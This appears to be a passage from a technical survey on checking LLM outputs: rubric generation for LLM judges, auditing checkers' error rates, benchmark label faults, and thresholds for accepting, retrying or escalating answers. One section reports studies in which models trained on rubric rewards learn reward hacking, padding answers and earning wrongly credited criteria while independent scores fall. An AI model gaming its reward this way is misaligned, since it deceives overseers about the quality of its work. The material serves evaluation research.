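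Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that a model-written rubric can be worse than no rubric, which seems to contradict the RubricBench table. They cite a result from *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in areas such as mathematics and coding, fell from 55.6% to 42.9% when it used rubrics it had written from the request alone.

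The same experiment included a second judge, Llama 3.1 405B, and a second benchmark, PPE, which contains human preferences between chatbot answers.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench (%) | GPT-4o, PPE (%) | Llama, JudgeBench (%) | Llama, PPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers in view | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
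| Refined with Shen and colleagues' method | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

The survey reports the result accurately. Scores fell by 10 to 16 points with both judges on both benchmarks when the model wrote the rubric without seeing any answers. But when the model saw eight sample answers first, GPT-4o gained 11 points on JudgeBench, and the other three results were within 2.4 points of using no rubric.

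Shen and colleagues' own method improves on this by splitting up any criterion that more than two of the sample answers meet, because such a criterion does little to distinguish between the answers. It also discards criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, removes duplicates, and reduces the weight of criteria that tend to give the same verdicts.

RubricBench's model-written rubrics also came from the request alone, so something else must explain why they helped there. One difference is that Shen and colleagues' judge checks each criterion separately, and an answer wins only if its total is strictly higher. Generic criteria often produce ties, and if ties count as errors, accuracy can fall below 50% even if the worse answer never scores higher. RubricBench's judges instead used the rubric to compare both answers and had to name a winner, so they could fall back on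 a general impression.

The other difference is how well the judge does without a rubric. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on RubricBench and on three broader benchmarks of answer pairs. Using its own rubrics raised the model's accuracy on RubricBench from 55.2% to 59.0%, but lowered its average accuracy on the other three from 87.0% to 78.5%. When a judge is usually right without a rubric, an incomplete one can make it overlook what matters.

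Even on RubricBench, the benefit is unreliable. Sun and colleagues ran five judges with and without rubrics the judges had written themselves, and three did worse with them. The averages were 57.3% with rubrics and 57.4% without. GPT-4o-mini fell from 56.1% to 51.8%, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' experiment it rose from 40.2% to 46.7%. The instructions for judging evidently make a large difference. On the safety pairs, three judges using their own rubrics scored about 50%, much better than the original 25% to 39% but no better than guessing.

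The advantage of human criteria was much more stable. With human rubrics, GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.1% in Sun and colleagues' test and 84.7% in the original. Both tests used the same pairs and criteria, so they confirm the result only for this benchmark.

*GenRubric* (2026) also found a gap between model-written and expert rubrics when it compared how they ranked the same answers to 700 questions from healthcare, finance, law and research. For rubrics written by Qwen3.5-397B, a large recent model, the rank correlation with expert rubrics was only 0.29.

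### Criteria that differ between models

If each model leaves out different things, a second model could supply what the first one missed. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, studied how much models agree with themselves and with one another. Their framework, GER-Eval, has a model write criteria for a type of task and then score outputs with them. They tested five models on dialogue, instruction-following, news summaries and summaries of biomedical papers.

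The models usually wrote five to eight criteria per task. When they saw only a description of the task, between 67% and 92% of their distinct criteria matched one that people had used. The human criteria here were broad qualities such as coherence. These are easy to match, which may help explain why the results look much better than RubricBench's hallucination rates. The measure also doesn't count omissions, so a rubric with "coherence" as its only item would score 100%.

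To test consistency, Siro and colleagues had each model apply its own criteria twice, once with scored examples and once without. Agreement ranged from 41% to 92%, and was below 70% in 9 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. They nevertheless describe the models as strongly consistent, with agreement typically between 70% and 90%.

Siro and colleagues report limited agreement between different models and conclude that the criteria depend on the model that wrote them. A developer who switches rubric-writing models may therefore unintentionally change the standard for acceptance. If a model tends to return to the same criteria, that would also help explain why sampling more rubrics from one model didn't close the gap on RubricBench.

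A second model may still lack the knowledge the task requires. When the five models applied human criteria, their scores correlated with people's at about 0.8 to 0.9 for dialogue and instruction-following, but below 0.3 for biomedical summaries. On specialist work, adding a missing criterion may not help if no available judge can apply it.

### Learning criteria from people's choices

Agentic Rubrics searches a program's code before writing criteria, which supplies facts that the request leaves out. In Support Vector Rubrics, Sun and colleagues instead use a record of which answers people preferred. They argue that models writing from a request describe good answers in general, while a useful criterion has to separate two answers that are close in quality. The method is named after the support vector machine, a classifier whose decision boundary depends on the examples closest to it.

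The method starts with 36,591 pairs from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences. A model compares the preferred and rejected answers in a pair and proposes criteria that distinguish them. The system merges these proposals into a bank of about 1,000 criteria.

It then learns which criteria to use for each request and how much each should count. For criterion *i*, a judge compares answers A and B and gives a value $z_i$. This is 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 if they get the same result, plus or minus 0.25 for the answer the judge prefers on that criterion. The overall comparison is

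$$F(A,B) = \sum_i \alpha_i w_i z_i,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the criterion's relevance to the request and $w_i$ is its general importance, which is the same for every request. A wins if *F* is positive.

Suppose plan A for the walking tour has rest breaks and no headings, and plan B has headings and no rest breaks. Both criteria have a relevance of 0.5, but rest breaks have an importance of 2 and headings 0.5. Then *F* = 0.5 × 2 × 1.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.25, or about 0.94, and A wins. If both criteria had the same importance, *F* would be 0.

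Training adjusts $\alpha$ and *w* so that the preferred answers score higher. The system then finds the pairs it still ranks incorrectly or ranks correctly by only a small margin. For each of these, a model writes a new answer that is plausible but worse than the preferred one, and the system looks for criteria that distinguish the two. It also removes criteria that contribute little. After three rounds, the bank of criteria is fixed, and the system selects six for each new request without seeing the answers.

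With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this raised accuracy on RubricBench from 59.0% with self-written rubrics to 82.8%, 0.3 points below the human rubrics. Four other judges using the same bank scored between 77.4% and 82.4%. Criteria can therefore transfer between models, even though the ones in GER-Eval seemed specific to the model that wrote them.

Most of the improvement depended on learning from people's choices how much weight to give each criterion. When Sun and colleagues kept the same criteria but weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%.

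The method needs no human-written rubrics, but it does need those preference labels. In discussing limitations, Sun and colleagues say they used preference data from a model judge and no human annotations, which conflicts with their use of HelpSteer3. They may mean the verdicts on individual criteria, which did come from a model.

HelpSteer3 is also one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long runs of text with the test data, but the remaining pairs could still reflect the same kinds of request and the same annotators' tastes. On the three broader benchmarks, the method averaged 87.2% and the judge with no rubric averaged 87.0%. The method scored 8.6 and 10.9 points lower than that judge on the two sets of safety questions. On RubricBench's safety pairs, it scored 83.8%, compared with 92.5% for the human rubrics.

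The learned and human criteria also led to different results on 307 of the 1,147 pairs, with the learned criteria right on 152 and the human criteria right on 155. In one of these pairs, a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction for graduate school. One answer was the revised text, and the other was a list of suggestions for improving it. The learned criteria favoured the suggestions for their clear bullet points because none of the criteria covered whether an answer had done what the user asked.

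## Measuring how often the check is wrong

A developer has to audit a checker to find out how often it is wrong, because its scores don't show this. An audit compares the checker's verdicts with trusted labels on a sample of candidates.

The sample should come from the work the checker will be used on. Zhou and colleagues found that a checker's error rate depends on which model produced the outputs it checks, so a rate measured on a public benchmark may not hold for a company's own reports or patches.

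The people who label the candidates shouldn't see the checker's verdicts, because the verdicts could sway them. They also need enough evidence to settle each case, not just the sources the generator used.

The audit should count false acceptances and false rejections separately for each kind of task, since an average can hide a weak spot. For example, Gandalf, the checker that opens original files, had trouble tracing values between sheets. The developer should also repeat the audit after changing the generator, the checker's model or the checker's instructions. Changing Gandalf's model reduced false acceptances but increased false rejections.

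### How many labels an audit needs

Only wrong candidates count towards the false acceptance rate, so their number limits how precisely an audit can measure it. The ablation figures from Wan and colleagues imply that DeepVerifier accepted 12 of 42 wrong answers, or 29%. One standard way to put a margin of error on such a share is the Wilson interval. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ candidates, its limits are

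$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z = 1.96$ gives a 95% interval. For 12 of 42, the interval runs from 17% to 44%. For the 10 of 48 correct answers that DeepVerifier rejected, it runs from 12% to 34%. These results can't settle whether DeepVerifier lets through a sixth of wrong answers or more than two fifths.

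A perfect result also has a margin of error. If a checker's actual false acceptance rate is $p$, the chance that it rejects all of $n$ wrong candidates is $(1-p)^n$, which is 4.6% when $p$ is 5% and $n$ is 60. Rejecting all 60 is fairly strong evidence that the rate is about 5% or less, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. The table applies the same 95% standard to other claims.

| Claim about the false acceptance rate | Wrong candidates needed if the checker accepts none | Wrong candidates needed if it accepts one |
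|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 14 | 22 |
| 10% or less | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or less | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or less | 299 | 473 |

These numbers hold only if the candidates are independent. Sixty wrong answers to the same ten questions are weaker evidence than wrong answers to sixty different questions. A developer who wants to make the 5% claim for each of five kinds of task needs about 60 wrong candidates of each kind.

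If the generator is right 90% of the time, finding 60 wrong candidates by random sampling takes about 600 labels. Sampling rejected candidates more heavily finds wrong ones with fewer labels, but the developer has to weight the results. Suppose a checker accepts 8,300 of 10,000 candidates and rejects 1,700. People label 300 of the accepted candidates and find 7 wrong, then label 100 of the rejected ones and find 47 wrong. Without weighting, the false acceptance rate would be 7 out of 54 wrong candidates, or 13%. Scaling each sample up to its full group gives about 194 wrong candidates accepted and 799 rejected, so the rate is about 20%.

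That estimate rests on only seven accepted errors. The 95% interval for 7 of 300 is 1.1% to 4.7%, and that uncertainty alone means the false acceptance rate could be from about 11% to 33%. Labeling more of the accepted candidates would help most, even though nearly all of them would turn out to be correct.

### Testing one part of the check at a time

An audit can show that a checker accepts a fifth of wrong answers without showing why. Planting a fault helps to find the cause. The tester takes a candidate that meets a criterion, edits it so that it no longer does, and sees whether the verdict changes. In the spreadsheet example, the tester would replace the formula with a typed number.

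Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a test of this kind on 493 criteria from HealthBench. For each criterion, the small model Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy it and another meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then judged both answers.

| Answer meant to satisfy the criterion | Answer meant to violate it | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Rejected | 37.7 |
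| Accepted | Accepted | 21.7 |
| Rejected | Rejected | 22.7 |
| Rejected | Accepted | 17.8 |

A judge that decided by coin toss would produce each of these outcomes 25% of the time. This one accepted 59% of the answers meant to pass and 40% of those meant to fail. Some pairs may not have differed as intended, although the researchers inspected them by hand. The judge is a small, old model, so its score is a poor guide to current judges, but the same test would work on any of them.

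Bagaria and colleagues also kept the answers the same and reversed the criteria. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% from another. They expected it to change every time, but an answer can fail both versions of a criterion. For example, an answer that doesn't mention vaccination neither recommends it nor advises against it. The judge failed 82.4% and 64.7% of the answers on both versions, and some of those verdicts may be right. It passed 0.8% and 3.1% on both versions, which is much harder to defend.

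Planted faults can also expose a gap in the rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding a recommendation for an unwarranted high-risk test changed a clinical answer's score by only 0.3 points, less than a harmless paraphrase did. This was because no criterion covered that mistake. Once the rubric included clauses that cancel credit for such mistakes, the same edit lowered the score by 5.8 points. The paraphrase is a control that shows how much scores move when nothing important has changed.

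A checker's catch rate on planted faults can't replace a false acceptance rate measured on real candidates, because planted faults may be easier or harder to notice than the generator's own mistakes.

To test the judge separately from the rubric, a developer can give several judges the same answers and rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) did this with answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, comparing each judge with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The figures are percentages of all verdicts.

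| Judge | Wrongly credited, medical | Wrongly denied, medical | Wrongly credited, science | Wrongly denied, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited almost twice as many criteria in science as in medicine. Qwen3-30B-A3B hardly ever missed a criterion that was met, but about a third of its verdicts wrongly marked a criterion as met. The paper calls these figures false-positive and false-negative rates, but together with the share of correct verdicts they add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts. The rate of false acceptance among unmet criteria must be higher.

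Replacing a model's criteria with human ones while keeping the same judge tests the criteria rather than the judge. In RubricBench, this replacement raised accuracy by about 26 points.

In another test, Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the wording of the criterion alone. On HealthBench, the classifier's balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. They report a similar pattern on ResearchRubrics, a set of research questions with their own rubrics.

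The classifier looks less impressive on plain accuracy. On the main HealthBench set, it was right 82.6% of the time for answers from the model Gemma, while always predicting the more common verdict would have been right 89.4% of the time. Balanced accuracy is still the fairer measure when one verdict is so common. The exact figures are uncertain, though, because one of the paper's tables gives the classifier 88.6% accuracy on answers from MedGemma and another gives 79.2%.

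Bagaria and colleagues argue that the right verdict shouldn't be predictable from the rubric alone. But even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, most answers are polite, but few name an exact starting dose. They acknowledge that difficulty could explain the result, so they added the reversal tests. Training the same classifier on experts' verdicts would show how much of the predictability comes from difficulty, but they didn't do this.

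The classifier, which never sees the candidate, is still a useful baseline for an audit. If a judge agrees with experts no more often than the classifier does, reading the candidate has not made the judge's verdicts more accurate.

### When the labels are wrong

An audit depends on its labels being correct, but even carefully prepared labels can be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the hidden tests that the Agentic Rubrics experiments used as ground truth. Engineers examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

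At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python type hints, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. A working solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't mention. One description reported a single bug in a function that finds modular roots, but the tests checked fixes for three bugs. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

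About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are faulty. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI put it in the set in 2024, so their review missed many of these faults. o3 consistently solved the 362 problems outside the audit, so they probably contain fewer tests that reject correct work, but they could still contain tests that accept wrong programs. An audit of unsolved problems is unlikely to find such tests, because they make a problem look solved.

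Faulty tests also reward a model for having seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem description didn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

Wrong labels can make a good checker look bad. Suppose a checker accepts 5% of wrong programs and 90% of correct ones. An audit uses 100 programs labeled wrong because they failed their tests, but 20 of them are correct. The checker accepts 4 of the 80 wrong programs and 18 of the 20 correct ones, so its measured false acceptance rate is 22% instead of 5%.

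People can correct wrong labels by rechecking each case where the checker and the label disagree. They should also recheck some cases where the two agree. If they recheck only disagreements, every corrected label makes the checker look better, and any mistake the checker shares with the label stays hidden.

Switching benchmarks doesn't remove the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but the news site NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

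### Why training changes the error rates

An audit measures a checker's errors on the candidates that the generator was producing at the time. If the developer then trains the generator on the checker's scores, the generator will produce different candidates. When the checker wrongly credits a certain kind of answer, training makes such answers more common, which researchers call reward hacking. The false acceptance rate can then rise even though the checker hasn't changed.

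Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with rubric scores as the reward. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. To check the judge's scores, they had a panel of three stronger models score the same answers with the same rubrics. The panel's scores were not used in training. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward rose steeply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off.

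Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

HealthBench scores, which don't depend on the training rubrics, followed the same pattern. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving and finished at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

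Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. In 36% of the cases, a criterion had several requirements and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer did not state. In the other 29%, it accepted a related but different claim, or an answer that was only on the right topic. Splitting up criteria that have several requirements should prevent many mistakes of the first kind.

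A more accurate judge doesn't help with faults that the rubric leaves out. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but the untrained model's on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on including something, so the model could raise its score by adding material.

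Model judgments made without a rubric aren't a reliable standard either. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models judged the answers of trained and untrained models without a rubric. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model. In science, one preferred the untrained model in 90% of comparisons and the other in 1%. People therefore need to provide some of the labels.

### Slowing the decline and noticing it

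*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same divergence and tested a remedy. At each training step, it randomly removes some criteria from the reward, so a shortcut that satisfies one criterion raises the reward only when that criterion is in use. The method scores all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

The table shows how Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't the training judge, scored Qwen3-8B on separate sets of questions. The last column is an average over steps 400 to 600.

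| Training reward | Best score (%) | Late in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical, about half removed at each step | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half removed at each step | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Removing criteria reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. In both subjects, stopping the ordinary training at its best point would have given a better model than training to the end with criteria removed. But the training judge's score gave no reason to stop. In the ordinary medical run, that score kept rising, to 72%, after Claude's score had peaked.

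Regular independent scoring can find that point if it starts early. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on a weighted sum lowered the score on separate physician-written criteria from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through training. In all four main runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

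Tracking each part of the rubric separately can also help. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some parts of the score fall while the total rises.

A developer can use these signs to decide when to stop training, but the signs don't measure the checker's new error rates. If the same checker will later screen the trained model's answers, people need to label a fresh sample of them, because the model has learned to produce what that checker rewards.

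## Deciding when to accept, retry or escalate

An audit gives a checker's error rates, but how far a user can trust an accepted answer also depends on how often the generator is right. Let $p$ be the generator's accuracy, $a$ the share of correct candidates that the checker accepts, and $b$ its false acceptance rate. (In the earlier formula for repeated draws, $a$ was a share of all candidates. Here it is a share of the correct ones.) Of all the candidates, a share $pa$ is correct and accepted, and a share $(1-p)b$ is wrong and accepted. Accepted accuracy is therefore

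$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

An acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by $a/b$. In the ablation by Wan and colleagues, DeepVerifier accepted about 79% of correct answers and 29% of wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplied the odds by about 2.8. The table shows the effect for generators of different accuracy, assuming the checker's error rates stay the same.

| Generator's accuracy | Accepted accuracy with DeepVerifier's rates | False acceptance rate needed for 95% |
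|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 1% |
| 53% (as in the ablation) | 76% | 5% |
| 80% | 92% | 17% |
| 90% | 96% | 38% |

On questions that the agent gets right only 20% of the time, most of the accepted answers would be wrong. For 95% of accepted answers to be correct in the ablation, DeepVerifier would have had to accept about 2 of the 42 wrong answers instead of 12. Accepting all 48 correct answers while still accepting the 12 wrong ones would have raised the share only to 80%.

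### Drawing again until something passes

A system that rejects an answer can sample new ones from the generator until the checker accepts one. As Iyengar's formula showed, drawing more independent answers to a question can't raise the chance of returning a correct one above the accepted accuracy for that question, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this ceiling with programming models of the time. They used the HumanEval benchmark's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests as ground truth. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also converted each number to a whole number. The program passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the hidden tests, which included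 decimals.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. In many cases, a weak model's passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so the weak model could never match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy by generating more programs.

Stroebl and colleagues then scored a correct program as 1, a wrong one as a negative number, and returning no program as 0. When a wrong program scored −4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison, even though extra attempts carried no penalty.

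They attribute this to differences in task difficulty. For Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated that 58% of tasks were easy, with an 87% success rate, and 42% were hard, with a 13% success rate. The tests accepted every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The model makes a second attempt only if the first fails the tests, so tasks that get a second attempt are more likely to be hard. These figures give the following results.

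| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Accuracy of programs that pass on this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 84% |
| Second | 83% | 58% |
| Third | 97% | 42% |

With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the system would return about 56 correct programs and 11 wrong ones, and nothing for the other 33 tasks. With unlimited attempts, it would return about 72 correct programs and 28 wrong ones, so the extra attempts would add about 16 correct programs and 17 wrong ones.

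How many attempts the system should make depends on how much harm a wrong program does compared with the benefit of a correct one. If the harm equals the benefit, a passing program is worth returning only if it is more than 50% likely to be correct, so the system should stop after two attempts. If the harm is four times the benefit, the program has to be more than 80% likely to be correct, and the system should stop after one attempt. If the harm is ten times the benefit, even the first attempt isn't worth making.

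These experiments used human-written tests that never rejected a correct program, so they don't show how model-written tests would behave. The best limit also varied between models. For Code Llama, it was much higher when the penalty for wrong programs was small.

Later work has added detail to the ceiling without removing it. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derived the cost and benefit of drawing until the checker accepts. If $s = pa+(1-p)b$ is the chance that the checker accepts a draw, the system needs $1/s$ draws on average, and it gains

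$$\frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{s}$$

in accuracy over a single unchecked draw. With DeepVerifier's rates and a question that the agent gets right 53% of the time, 1.8 draws would gain about 23 percentage points. A checker that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often gains nothing, however many draws the system makes.

Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs were more likely to pass the tests on three programming benchmarks. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but they measured a different quantity, the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve. Both findings can hold because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs.

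Iyengar also tested how to divide a fixed budget between generating and checking. Fixed rules, such as always using the strongest model or always asking more judges, each had at least one setting where they fell 2.5 percentage points or more below the best choice in hindsight. A plan based on a small labelled trial came within 0.8 points of the best choice on new tasks. Developers therefore shouldn't copy the number of attempts from another system.

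### Retrying with something new

The ceiling applies to blind resampling, where a rejection only triggers another draw. A retry can do better if it raises the generator's chance of being right. For example, when DeepVerifier finds a 2003 paper in a catalogue, the next attempt at the earliest-publication question starts with that paper as evidence, which the first attempt lacked.

Retrying with new evidence can be much more reliable than retrying blind. DeepVerifier rejected 40 answers in the ablation, and 10 of them were correct. Suppose a blind second attempt at those 40 questions would also be right 25% of the time. If DeepVerifier's error rates stayed the same, only 48% of the answers it accepted on the second attempt would be correct. If new evidence raised the agent's accuracy on these questions to 50%, that share would rise to 73%.

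Even then, an answer accepted on the second attempt would be less reliable than one accepted on the first, because the checker has already accepted answers to the easy questions. New evidence raises the accuracy that retries can reach, but the checker's false acceptances still limit it. This is consistent with DeepVerifier's retry results, which improved for a few rounds and then levelled off.

A retry therefore makes sense only if the checker has added information since the last attempt, such as a specific fault, a source or a failed test. If it returns only a low score, the next attempt will be almost as uninformed as the first.

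### Three outcomes and two thresholds

A system that can escalate may accept a candidate, reject it or send it for review. To choose between these options, it needs $q$, the probability that this candidate is correct. The developer has to estimate $q$ by labelling a sample of candidates with similar scores, because a raw score such as 3 out of 4 isn't itself the probability of being correct.

Suppose that accepting a wrong candidate costs $W$, rejecting a correct one costs $L$, and a review costs $R$ and always finds the truth. Accepting a candidate then costs $W(1-q)$ on average, rejecting it costs $Lq$, and reviewing it costs $R$. The cheapest option gives the two thresholds:

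- Accept if $q > 1 - R/W$.
- Reject if $q < R/L$, and retry if there is something new to try.
- Otherwise, escalate.

If accepting a wrong candidate carries a loss of 50, rejecting a correct one a loss of 20, and a review a loss of 5, the system should accept automatically only when $q$, the probability that the candidate is correct, is above 90%. It should reject when $q$ is below 25% and send the candidate for review in between. These losses are invented, and a developer would have to estimate them from the harm a wrong answer does and the time a reviewer spends.

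With these costs, people should still review every answer DeepVerifier accepts. Its accepted answers were 76% accurate, so accepting one automatically would cost 50 × 0.24, or 12, on average, more than twice the cost of a review. A quarter of its rejected answers were correct, which is exactly the lower threshold, so rejecting one automatically would cost the same on average as reviewing it.

DeepVerifier would be more useful where mistakes cost less. If a wrong acceptance cost less than about 21, accepting the whole group would cost less than reviewing it. And if labels showed that more than 90% of the answers DeepVerifier scored 4 were correct, the system could accept those and send only the 3s for review.

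The thresholds also depend on how accurate reviewers are and how much a review costs. If reviewers miss a fifth of wrong candidates, a review is worth less and the upper threshold falls from 90% to 87.5%. If reviewers are perfect but a review costs more than about 14, review never has the lowest expected cost. The system should then accept any candidate with more than a 71% chance of being correct and reject the rest.

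### What should trigger a review

Many checkers don't produce a reliable probability, so developers also escalate when particular events occur. Each event exposes only some errors.

| Reason to escalate | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The judge has low confidence | Questions beyond the judge's knowledge, or unclear criteria | Wrong verdicts given with high confidence |
| Judges or models disagree | Mistakes that only some of them make | Mistakes that they share |
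| A must-have item fails | A specific unmet requirement | Requirements that the rubric leaves out |
| The checker can't get the evidence | Claims that nobody has tested | Evidence that is available but misleading |
| The retry budget runs out | Questions that the agent can't solve, and correct answers that the checker keeps rejecting | Wrong answers accepted on an early attempt |

If an output fails a must-have item, retrying is usually the best first step, because the failed item identifies what to fix. If several different attempts fail the same item, the item itself may be over-specified, and a person should review both the item and the attempts.

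A checker needs a separate result for "could not check". If the catalogue is offline, a search for papers from before 2009 will find none, and a judge that has to answer yes or no may treat this as support for the claim that the first paper appeared in 2009. The system should escalate any important claim that could not be checked.

When the system reaches its retry limit, it shouldn't return the last candidate by default. If it escalates the case, the reviewer will work faster with all the candidates, the objections to each and the evidence behind them.

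Researchers have studied low confidence more than any other trigger for retrying or escalating, but judges' confidence is often too high. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4-turbo predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and it agreed with people 72% of the time. The average gap between its confidence and its actual agreement was about 22 percentage points, whether they asked the model for its confidence or used the probability it assigned to its choice.

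To improve on this, they prompted the judge five times, each time with examples of a different person's choices, and averaged the results. When these simulated annotators disagreed, confidence was low. The average gap fell below 10 points.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Even with better confidence estimates, a developer still has to choose the threshold. Jung and colleagues do this with a labelled calibration set (500 comparisons in their main experiments). They start with a very strict threshold, count how often the judge's confident verdicts disagree with people, and use that count to calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. They lower the threshold step by step and stop before the upper limit exceeds the target.

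Suppose the target is at most 10% disagreement, and the developer accepts a 10% risk that the calibration sample is misleading. If the judge is confident on 100 of the calibration cases, the method allows at most 5 disagreements among them, whereas relying on the observed rate alone would allow 10.

The method guarantees that, with at least 90% probability, people will agree with at least 90% of the judge's confident verdicts on new cases. When the judge isn't confident, the case goes to a stronger judge with its own confidence threshold, and if no judge is confident, the system abstains. The experiments used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo as judges, from cheapest to most expensive.

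The table shows results on pairs of summaries with a target of 90% agreement. The researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different calibration samples.

| Method | Comparisons judged (%) | Runs that reached the target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo judges when at least 90% confident | 89.6 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold set by the observed error rate | 57.7 | 47.5 |
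| Three judges with guaranteed thresholds | 55.7 | 90.8 |

With the guaranteed thresholds, the system reached the target about twice as often as with thresholds based on the observed error rate, and it judged almost as many comparisons. But it still left 44% of the comparisons without a verdict. On chatbot answers with a target of 85%, it judged 63% of comparisons, and GPT-4-turbo supplied only 17.5% of those verdicts.

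The guarantee covers agreement with what most people prefer, which can differ from the truth. If most annotators would accept the 2009 answer because the profile page looks official, a judge that accepts it counts as right. Better labels would solve this, since the calculation works with any kind of label.

The guarantee also requires the calibration cases and the new ones to come from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others, and more than 90% of runs still reached the target. This suggests that the method can tolerate a change of generator, but a generator trained on the judge's scores would be a much harder test. And because the guarantee covers the average over all confident verdicts, the error rate on a rare kind of task can still be high.

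*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applied a similar method to judging whether answers to factual questions are true. The judge first relies on what it learned in training. If its uncertainty exceeds one threshold, it searches the web and judges again. If its uncertainty then exceeds a second threshold, it abstains and marks the case for human review. With a target of at most 20% wrong verdicts, Qwen3-14B could settle about 45% of cases from one set of trivia questions without searching.

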